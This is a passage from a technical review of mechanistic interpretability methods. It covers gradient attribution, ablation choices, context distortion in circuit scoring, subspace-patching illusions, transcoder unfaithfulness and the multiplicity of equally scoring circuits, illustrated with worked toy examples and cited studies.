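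Cavus and colleagues still conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. Their figures for trivia questions support this only weakly. Switching off nine selected neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a difference of one percentage point. The significance test they report compares the result for the selected neurons with the untouched model, not with the random neurons. If the selected neurons produced false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Doubling their activity also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%. The probe kept neurons with weights of either sign, so some of the nine may be associated with correct answers, which would make the direction of the effect harder to interpret.

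Clustering by co-activation picks out whole groups of units that tend to be active on the same inputs. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tested such groups by ablation. Xu recorded how strongly each attention head focused on any single token in each of 2,000 examples, then clustered the heads and compared the effect of ablating one candidate group with that of ablating each of five random groups of the same size. Xu ran this test in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, on natural text and on a synthetic pattern-completion task. In all four cases, ablating the candidate group raised the loss more than ablating any of the random groups.

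These four successes need qualification. Xu used labels from an earlier supervised analysis to set the number of clusters and pick the candidate, so co-activation alone did not find the groups. One time in six, ablating a group with no special role would do more damage than ablating any of the five random groups. In the case Xu calls the cleanest, ablating five heads in OLMo's first layer raised the loss by 1.85, against an average of 0.60 for random groups. But the intact model got only 1% of those examples right, so there was little behaviour to explain.

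The result was the opposite in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Clustering found no usable signal until Xu sorted the examples by which sub-networks they used. The clusters then matched known types of head better than clusters from randomly sorted examples did, by about three standard deviations. But ablating the best group improved the model's predictions. Xu points out that heads can fire together because something upstream drives them all, or because they all add a similar bias that the rest of the network has to cancel.

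An attention pattern is no more reliable as a score. Xu found that, at one point in training, ablating heads that attended sharply to the previous token had no measurable effect. Other heads affected the output about two billion training tokens before their characteristic attention pattern appeared.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching, the basic gradient score, multiplies the size of a proposed change by the output's sensitivity to it. Let a be a latent's activity on the current prompt, a* its value after the intervention (0 for zero ablation), and m the output metric. Then

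score = (a* − a) × ∂m/∂a

where the derivative is its value in the intact network. A latent with an activity of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 gets a score of −0.6 for zero ablation. This is the effect that the ablation would have if m were a straight line in a.

Gradient-based scoring takes much less compute than ablating each latent separately. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for every latent, plus another forward pass if the replacement values come from a second prompt. Ablating 425,984 latents one by one would take 425,984 runs per prompt, although zero ablation can skip the inactive ones.

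The straight-line assumption fails when the output saturates. Suppose that m = min(a, 1) and a = 2. A small change in a has no effect, so the derivative and the score are both 0, but zeroing a would lower m from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the derivative over the whole path from a to a*:

score = (a* − a) × (average of ∂m/∂a along the path)

Here the derivative is 0 while a falls from 2 to 1, and 1 while it falls from 1 to 0. The average is 0.5, so the score is −1, which is exact. In practice, researchers average over several points on the path, and each point needs its own backward pass.

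The result also depends on which latents change. In the table, a and a′ both start at 2, and each entry is the drop in output that a method attributes to zeroing a.

| Output | Ablating a alone | Gradient at the start | Integrated, only a moves | Integrated, a and a′ move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| min(a, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(a + a′, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, either latent alone can produce the full output. Ablating only a therefore has no effect, and integrating along a path where only a changes also gives zero. When both latents change together, each gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to the full drop of 2.

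Gradient scores exclude a latent that nothing downstream uses, as the first row shows. They can still include a latent with a steep local slope and a small total effect. For example, if m = max(a − 1.9, 0) and a = 2, setting a to zero lowers m by only 0.1, but the gradient estimate is 2. Gradient scores also can't show whether a label is correct. The 55 latents that Marks and colleagues judged irrelevant to profession entered the classifier's circuit because they did influence its output.

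The approximation often works well for effects on the output. Guo and colleagues found it almost exact for small steering edits. Its estimates still had the right sign for nearly all latents when the edit matched a latent's highest recorded activity, but at five times that size they were off by more than half for most latents. Sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights. We would expect this from a score that estimates ablation effects, so the comparison does not show that the chosen latents form the mechanism.

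The effect of one latent on another is harder to estimate. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of top-scoring latents at each token and set the rest to zero. Across five public pairs of such SAEs, zeroing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. The usual gradient calculation holds the set of active latents fixed, so it misses any that switch on. In one Pythia-70M pair, its median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Applying the predicted changes and then selecting the top latents again cut the error to 12%.

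Yet the corrected values were worse at predicting what the model would do. When Li wrote them back into the network, the resulting change in its verb preference differed from the true change by 0.285 on average, compared with 0.146 for the uncorrected values and 0.237 for assuming no change at all. Latents that switch on or off make the SAE's reconstruction change more than the real activation does. In the intact network, a change in the SAE's error term cancels the excess, but the test held that term fixed. An arrow in a circuit diagram can therefore mislead readers about the network even when it describes the latents correctly. The corrected gradient method was also slower than rerunning the relevant part of the network, taking 10.3 milliseconds rather than 2.93 for the 48 interventions in a timing test on a data-centre GPU.

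### Ablating one latent at a time

Direct ablation measures the effect that gradients approximate. The result is exact for that intervention, but each latent normally needs its own run on each prompt. Ablation filters out unused copies and latents whose effect is only local, but, like gradients, it doesn't filter out mislabelled latents. A weakness more specific to ablation is that it misses latents with backups, because the backup compensates when the latent is ablated.

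*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this to a problem in the philosophy of causation. On the counterfactual view, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose that Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If either rock were removed, the other would still break the bottle, so on this view neither rock caused the break. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the last row of the table is a numerical example of it.

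Preemption is a related case in which one cause stops another from acting. Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's hits nothing. Similarly, some attention heads take over only when researchers ablate the head that normally performs the task. Mueller expects single ablation to find the main head but miss the backup unless someone ablates the main head first. This assumes that the backup only partly compensates for the loss, since if it compensated fully, single ablation would miss the main head too.

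Researchers have documented backup heads, but Mueller concedes that, when he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He notes that effects in neural networks usually add up, so each contributor makes a measurable difference.

He recommends more varied prompts, searches over sets of components, and interventions that restore components as well as remove them. In the earlier redundant pair, the output is the larger of a and a′. Restoring a after zeroing both latents brings the output back from 0 to 2, so this test finds a latent that removal alone misses. If the output is instead the smaller of the two, restoring a alone does nothing, so a search needs both tests.

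Scoring every latent by its effect on the final output can also hide the earlier steps of a computation. Marks and colleagues found a latent in Pythia-70M that promotes the next item in a sequence, but their circuit showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller reran their method with that latent's activity as the target instead of the model's output. In the new circuit, latents for particular numbers fed latents for lists of numbers, which fed latents for increasing sequences.

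In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) found that single ablation could not rank most of the thousands of latents they tested. They used the name-completion task and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write into several later layers. For each latent, they measured the effect of replacing its value with its value on a corrupted prompt. On average, only 185 latents in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had a nonzero effect. The others tied at zero, so their order was random. Attribution patching, which here sums a latent's estimated effects through all the layers it writes to, still gave them distinct scores.

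The table gives the divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, so lower is better. The sizes count a latent once for each token position where it appears.

| Model and score | 50 latents | 100 latents | 200 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, single ablation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, gradient | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, single ablation | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
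| Llama-3.2-1B, gradient | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

Single ablation chose slightly better circuits of 50 latents, but adding more latents barely improved them. Chen and colleagues attribute the zero effects to redundancy and the plateau to the random order of the latents with zero effect. The Llama figures do not quite fit that explanation. An average of 255 latents had nonzero effects, so few of the top 200 can have been random picks, yet the last 150 of them barely helped. Latents that matter mainly in combination may have ranked too low. An effect of exactly zero is also odd in a network built mostly from smooth functions, and rounding in low-precision arithmetic could explain some of them.

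To find latents that matter in combination, they added an interaction term to the gradient score. Let M be the share of the metric that a set of latents recovers. For a latent b near the cutoff and a latent c already in the circuit,

synergy(b, c) = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

A positive value raises b's rank. With 50 latents, this lowered the divergence from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma and from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama, though the Gemma result only matches single ablation. One latent selected only because of this method fires on words beginning with "J". It had positive synergy with a later latent for given names and negative synergy with a latent for "Jacob", which suggests that the "J" and "Jacob" latents carry overlapping evidence. The method ignores negative values, so it does not remove duplicates.

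*MIB* (2025) benchmarks circuit-finding methods on shared tasks and models. Gradient attribution and methods that learn a mask over the network's parts did best. The benchmark scores circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour, so a high rank is not evidence that a method avoids proxies.

### When equally good models disagree

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether one ranking of input features can hold for every model trained on the same data. The three are independent researchers. They define three properties that such a ranking might have, using φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f:

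- It is faithful to f if it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features.

Their theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models disagree about the order of some pair of features. Suppose j matters more than k in model f, but less than k in model f′. A complete ranking has to order the pair, so say it puts j first. If it is stable, it also puts j first for f′, but being faithful to f′ requires putting k first.

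The proof is so short because the premise already contains nearly all of the conclusion. Caraker and colleagues defend the premise with a symmetry argument. If two collinear features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with their importances swapped. If the training procedure treats the two features alike, the random seed determines which ranks higher, and each order occurs half the time. Features that are correlated but not interchangeable can keep a stable order. The researchers report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also verified the theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language, which confirms the logic but not that the premise holds for a given dataset. They propose averaging the importances over many retrained models and reporting near-equal features as tied.

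In this theorem, "faithful" and "complete" describe a ranking. They are different from the circuit scores called faithfulness and completeness.

The theorem concerns retrained models, so it does not limit what researchers can learn about a circuit in one fixed network, where they can measure the effect of ablating a given latent. It is relevant to sparse probes, because a probe is a trained model whose inputs, the network's neurons, are correlated. Cavus and colleagues had the same problem when they refitted their probes on resampled data instead of changing the seed. The list of hallucination neurons changed even though the network stayed fixed. Averaging the weights over many such fits would show which neurons are effectively tied.

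## Checking what an ablation score rewards

Ablation shows exactly how the output changes when a researcher replaces an activation. But the replacement alters the network, and a circuit can score well in the altered network for reasons unrelated to how the intact network computes its output, even in an example with only four latents.

### A constant that passes both tests

Suppose a network has to answer "yes" if a certain word appears in the prompt and "no" otherwise. It answers "yes" whenever this margin is positive:

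margin = max(a, a′) + g − h − 1.5

Latents a and a′ are both 3 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. Latents g and h are 5 on every prompt, so they cancel. The margin is therefore 1.5 with the word and −1.5 without it, and the network is always right.

A researcher tests g as a one-latent circuit, using only prompts that contain the word. If she zeroes everything except g, the margin is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, and the answer is right every time. If she zeroes only g, the margin is 3 − 5 − 1.5 = −3.5, and the answer is wrong every time. By these tests g is sufficient and necessary, but it has the same value on every prompt, so it carries no information about the word.

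After normalisation, g even scores higher than the latents that detect the word. The margin is −1.5 when everything is zeroed, so g has a faithfulness of (3.5 + 1.5) / (1.5 + 1.5), or 1.67. Its necessity is also 1.67. The table gives the scores of four circuits on prompts that contain the word. For the last two columns, the researcher replaces latents with their averages over a balanced set, in which half the prompts contain the word.

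| Circuit | Faithfulness, zero | Necessity, zero | Faithfulness, average | Necessity, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| g and h | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a and a′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Normally, h cancels the 5 that g adds to the margin. Zeroing everything except g removes h, so the margin rises far above zero. Zeroing g alone leaves nothing to offset h, so the margin falls far below zero. Zeroing both together has no effect.

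Adding prompts without the word shows that g is not sufficient on its own. With everything else zeroed, g produces "yes" on every prompt, so it agrees with the intact network on only 50% of a balanced set. But g still looks necessary, because zeroing it lowers agreement from 100% to 50%, just as zeroing both a and a′ does. That impression disappears when g is replaced with its average instead of zero. The average is 5, the value g already had, so agreement stays at 100%.

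The averages must also come from a balanced set. If every prompt in the set contains the word, a and a′ average 3, so a network with every latent at its average still outputs "yes" with the full margin of 1.5. That leaves no gap between the intact and ablated networks for a circuit to recover, so the faithfulness formula divides by zero.

The intact network would still fail without g, because something has to offset h. A diagram could correctly show g and h as a cancelling pair, but labelling g as the word detector would make it a description of a proxy circuit.

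### When the score prefers the worse circuit

How often do such distortions mislead someone who has to choose between two real candidates? Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would normally do better. They calculated two numbers for each circuit:

- Validation faithfulness, F, is the divergence between the output probabilities of the full model and the circuit on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.
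- Held-out behaviour, Q, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts where the circuit agrees with the intact model, including the model's mistakes.

The score misranks a pair of circuits if the one with the lower Q has the higher F. To measure Q, they always resampled the signals outside the circuit, using three donor prompts for each test prompt. For F, they tried resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation in turn, so the candidates and their order by Q stayed fixed while the score changed.

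The circuits consist of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them instead of latents, but the scores work the same way. Four of the 14 tasks come from published analyses of small language models. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, each trained to implement a known mechanism.

Geng and colleagues first tested F without searching for circuits. They took the published or known circuit for each task and replaced some of its components, from a single one up to 75% of them, with components from outside the circuit. Under resampling, F misranked some pairs of these edited circuits in all 14 tasks, at rates from 0.7% to 16.3%.

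The choice of ablation had a much larger effect on one task, Greater-Than, where GPT-2 Small has to complete a range of years with a later year. Here the misranking rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation. A coin flip would misrank at most half the pairs. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the circuit it preferred had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average. (For this task, Q counts any later year as correct, whether or not the intact model gave the same one.)

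Zero ablation sometimes ranked circuits more accurately than mean ablation. When Geng and colleagues compared the published name-completion circuit with edited versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9%.

Misranking was also common among circuits found by automated methods. The table covers the four language-model tasks. EAP scores each connection by attribution patching, and EAP-IG uses integrated gradients. ACDC deletes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep. The last column gives the average difference in Q between the two circuits in each pair that resampling misranked.

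| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Loss in Q, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

The losses under resampling are small. With 100 test prompts and three donors each, a task with one answer per prompt gives 300 answers, so a loss of one or two points is about three to six answers. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for these pairs, so some of the reversals may be sampling error in Q. Large losses are rarer. Across all three kinds of ablation, Geng and colleagues made 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the language-model tasks. In 1,354 of them, three versions of F all ranked the circuit with the lower Q above the other, and in 144 of those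 the loss was at least five points.

### Restoring the context

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. During the test, a circuit's components keep computing, but some of their inputs are replaced with values from another prompt, an average or zero. A circuit can therefore score well because it works well with the replacement inputs. In the example with four latents, g scores well under zero ablation only because h is missing from its context.

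They tested this explanation on 100 pairs of equal-sized circuits from the discovery experiment, 50 from the language-model tasks and 50 from InterpBench. They chose pairs whose Q values differed by at least half a point and which F had misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They then restored some of the replaced signals to their intact-model values in any circuit that lacked them, and recalculated F. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. A set counted as a success only if F then ranked the better circuit higher on both groups of prompts.

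The same procedure works in the small example. If the researcher gives each circuit the intact values of whichever of g and h it lacks, the margin for g alone falls from 3.5 to −1.5, so that circuit now gives the wrong answer. The margin for the circuit of a and a′ stays at 1.5.

Restoration reversed 96 of the 100 rankings, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In resampling, a donor signal that is normal on its own prompt can still disrupt a circuit processing a different prompt. In 60 pairs, restoring a set limited to about 5% of the components that receive replaced signals was enough to reverse the ranking. The typical set affected one such component and 17 connections.

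These reversals show that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher. They are weaker evidence that the original rankings were wrong, because all 100 pairs were already misranked. The result therefore doesn't show how often the same search, with 50 attempts per pair, would overturn a correct ranking. Restored signals may also supply information that a circuit couldn't compute itself, which is why Geng and colleagues offer restoration as a diagnosis, not as a better score.

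A more basic difficulty is that Q measures the circuit under resampling, which also distorts the circuit's context, so Q doesn't show how the circuit works in the intact model. When zero ablation and Q disagree, it means that the two interventions favour different circuits, and we can call one circuit worse only if we accept resampling as the standard. When F also uses resampling, much of the disagreement may arise because Q and F are calculated differently. Q falls when the top answer changes, which can happen after only a small shift in probabilities, while a large shift that leaves the top answer the same lowers only F.

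Some evidence supports Q as a standard. The published name-completion circuit agrees with the intact model on 99% of answers, and replacing a fifth of its connections lowers the average to 66%. But other circuits can have a higher Q than a mechanism known to be real. On one InterpBench task, the known mechanism had a Q of 97.78%, while the 30 circuits from EAP-IG averaged 100%. Geng and colleagues accept that matching answers does not establish a shared mechanism. Their results therefore show that faithfulness does not reliably predict behaviour under resampling, which is a narrower finding than that it fails to identify real mechanisms.

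### What counts as ablating the rest

These choices had already raised concern in 2024, when *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, listed six decisions behind an ablation test. Researchers choose the size of the units, the replacement value and the token positions. They also decide whether to ablate whole units, single connections or complete paths, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to do so inside or outside the circuit. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

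Miller and colleagues tried several combinations of ablation choices on the published name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Other reasonable choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating individual connections at the specified token positions, which best matches the discoverers' description of the circuit, gave a median score well above 100%.

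Even the order of averaging changed the score. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 higher than the wrong one on one prompt and 0.1 higher on another, while the circuit scores it 3 and 1 higher. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4 / 4.1, or 98%, but dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. On the real circuit, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. So although the average was good, the circuit did not behave like the model on many prompts.

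Miller and colleagues also showed that the replacement value can decide which circuit is correct. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head uses each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information intact, and the connection that carries it can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection has to stay. Three discovery methods had seemed to fail on this model because the reference circuit was based on zero ablation while the methods used resampling. When the ablations matched, the methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

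Similarly, for g and h, zero ablation, unlike mean ablation, treats constants that keep the threshold in place as part of the mechanism. Either can be the right test, but a label such as "detects the word" is a claim about what distinguishes prompts, so mean ablation is the better test for it.

A circuit diagram usually shows only some of the connections between its nodes. An edge-level test keeps only those connections and ablates the rest. A source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any node with at least one outgoing connection in the diagram, so it runs a larger circuit than the diagram shows. Geng and colleagues found that one InterpBench mechanism had 30 listed connections, but reproducing the behaviour of its nodes required 587.

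*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that source-level evaluation raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points over edge-level evaluation. A reader who sees only the source-level figure could credit a sparse diagram with accuracy that depends on many connections it omits. But keeping more connections does not always raise a score. Miller and colleagues found higher scores for the name-completion circuit when they ablated connections than when they ablated whole nodes, possibly because the stricter test also cut connections that work against the right name.

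### Patching or averages in weight-sparse transformers

Researchers who train a network to be interpretable still have to choose how to ablate it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. The sparsest models kept as few as one in a thousand. The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, ablating every node outside the circuit by setting it to its average value over the training data.

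Gao and colleagues preferred mean ablation to activation patching, which is resample ablation with a paired prompt. In early experiments, they found that patching made good scores much easier to achieve but gave unsatisfying circuits. In one of their tasks, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in a pair differ only in how the code creates the variable, so patching leaves all information about the variable's name in place. A circuit can therefore pass without the part that copies the name to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to look up the type.

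They concede that ablating with averages is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from ordinary inputs, and requires activations with the same claimed meaning to be interchangeable. They argue that unrealistic activations should harm a circuit far more often than they help it. They also checked that ablating the circuit itself badly damages the model.

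That defence is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance. It is weaker for one found by search, because a search can try many combinations and keep the exceptions. g also passes the necessity check. A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme found such exceptions when replicating the work on two-layer models, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). The replication used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits. It therefore does not directly test the averages that Gao and colleagues used.

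Some nodes changed their role once the rest of the network was removed. One responded to female names in the pruned circuit but to male names in the original model. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly over all the tokens, and the circuit worked only because its remaining nodes were nearly inactive on all other tokens. Pruning even found a circuit for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".

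The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. In all the prompts used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name worked just as well. The researcher repeated the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that reached a low enough loss. Many used the second name and failed when both names had the same gender. The original model got 81% of those prompts right, so it could not have relied on that rule.

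Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, may partly explain why the circuits are so small. Suppose a circuit contributes only a tenth of the usual signal for the right answer. If ablation also shrinks the whole vector to a tenth of its size, normalisation multiplies what remains by ten, which brings the signal back to its usual strength. Fixing the scale at its value in the intact model led to much larger circuits. However, this change improved performance on the same-gender prompts in one model and worsened it in another, so rescaling cannot be the whole problem.

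A commenter on the post suggested that a search can also ablate important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The proposed remedy is an adversary that chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate to make the circuit fail. In the earlier example, the adversary would defeat g by leaving h in place, and it would defeat a and a′ by leaving h in place and zeroing g. Only circuits that contained g, h and at least one word detector would survive, so this test favours complete circuits over minimal ones.

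### A patch through an unused pathway

The methods so far replace the whole value of a node. Researchers can also patch a single direction within an activation vector, which seems more precise. To patch direction v from prompt A into prompt B, they measure how far each activation extends along v and give B the value from A:

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) v

Here v has length one, and p_A and p_B are the two measurements. v may not represent a property even if the output changes as it would if B had A's value of that property.

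*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a small network in which that conclusion fails. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0 and x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always x. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

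Suppose that x is 1 on prompt B and 3 on prompt A. A successful patch should change the output from 1 to 3.

| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Patching the equal mix works as well as patching the third value. The mix measures differently on the two prompts because the first hidden value differs. The patch writes that difference along the whole direction, which also changes the second hidden value from 0 to 1. The network multiplies this value by 2, so the output rises to 3 through a pathway that is normally inactive.

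Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. They used gradient descent to find directions that, when patched, would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. Patching one direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But patching the whole MLP increased that preference by 8%, and the original analysis of this circuit had found no significant role for that layer.

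The weights provide a further check. The MLP's hidden vector has 3,072 dimensions, but the matrix that carries it to the residual stream has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that the matrix discards. This should have made little difference if the direction worked through a pathway the model normally uses, but the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They ran a similar check on a direction in the residual stream, using the later weights, and the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Other experiments also suggested that the model uses this second direction.

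In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. Even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credit the examples with advancing the field.

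The small network gives their first objection some force. In any linear network of this kind, the effect of a patch is

(x_A − x_B) × (how strongly the input drives v) × (how strongly v drives the output)

For the third value, the last two factors are both 1. For the equal mix, they are 1/√2 and 2/√2, which also multiply to 1, so the calculation doesn't single out either direction as real. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden values would make the mix take the role of the third value, so the labels in this example are artificial.

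They argue that a trained transformer is different because a similar rotation would have to combine activations from separate components. The MLP could also contain two signals that cancel, like g and h, with the patch changing only one of them. They consider this unlikely because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. The dispute is partly about what to call a mechanism, but the measurements are useful either way. If patching a direction has a large effect but patching the whole layer has none, more evidence is needed to show that the model uses that direction.

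An SAE latent could produce the same illusion if its encoder read from a direction that has no effect on later layers and its decoder wrote to a direction that is normally inactive. SAE training should discourage this, because writing to a direction in which the data never vary doesn't help reconstruct the data.

### A transcoder that computes the answer differently

When a researcher replaces part of a network with a transcoder and ablates the transcoder's latents, the results show how the transcoder computes its outputs, but the original part may compute the same outputs differently.

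*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. The layer handles each number separately, using one unit for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these units.

Olah then added many copies of one list, p, which starts with three 1s and is otherwise 0. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder gained a new latent that detected p as a whole and produced the correct output for it. The latents for the three separate numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to p. This happened because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three. The original layer has no unit for p and processes it like any other list.

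Suppose the new latent adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and sets any negative result to 0. It writes its value to all three outputs. On p it gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. Keeping only this latent preserves the answer on p, and ablating it destroys the answer, so it passes both tests.

If the second number falls to 0.5, the layer outputs (1, 0.5, 1). The latent's value becomes 0.5, so the transcoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) if no other latent switches on. Each of the layer's outputs depends on only one input, while each of the transcoder's outputs depends on all three near p.

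The Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input, captures this difference. When Olah penalized mismatches between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's, the latent for p disappeared, but the latents for the three numbers remained slightly distorted. A transcoder might also avoid the penalty by adding latents that change the slopes but are barely active. In real models, a perfect match may not be desirable, because neurons that serve several features add small slopes that a clean explanation should leave out.

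Olah describes the results as very preliminary. They show that training can produce this kind of proxy, but not how common it is in language models. Transcoders that each have to predict the true output of a single layer are also limited in how far they can diverge from the model, because every layer's output has to match even if the computation inside the layer differs.

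## Handling several circuits with the same score

Even with a well-chosen ablation, several circuits can reach the same score, and a researcher who runs one search will see only one of them. In small networks, where researchers can check every candidate, such ties are normal.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the field's tests. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

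Next, Méloux and colleagues interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A single neuron can often fit more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts every value above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if she sets the threshold at 1.5. They accepted a set of gate labels for a circuit only if each gate's value followed from the gates feeding it. An average of 535.8 sets of labels per circuit met this condition, or 45,543 in total.

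They also worked in the opposite direction, first choosing an algorithm and then looking for neurons that implement it. To pass, the algorithm's output had to keep matching the network's when the researchers changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network. They tried two of the 56 suitable formulas for XOR. Both passed, and in total there were 159 ways to match their steps perfectly to neurons.

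As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, or labelled circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, and joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network.

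The circuit counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit, so some of the 85 may be trivial variants of each other. But such variants can't explain why one circuit has hundreds of valid sets of labels, or why two different algorithms both fit. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

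### Two circuits with 4% in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports similar ties in GPT-2 on the name-completion task. The researchers found one circuit with a learned mask, then repeated the search with a penalty for using any connection from the first circuit. With all other connections zeroed, each circuit still scored the right name higher on every prompt. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the 2,351 distinct connections. On eight other test sets, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

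The researchers explain the ties mathematically. Many different subsets of the contributions to the residual stream add up to nearly the same total. If the right answer scores γ higher than the second-highest answer, it stays first in any circuit that shifts every answer's score by less than γ/2. When γ is 3, the right answer could lose 1.4 and the second-highest gain 1.4 without changing the result. A large network has so many subsets that some very different ones will fall within this tolerance. The proof omits normalisation and treats the network as locally linear, so it explains why we should expect ties but not how many GPT-2 has.

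A stricter score should therefore leave fewer ties, and for one method it did. The overlap between its two least similar runs rose from 6.4% when circuits only had to choose the right name to 34% when they had to match the model's full output probabilities.

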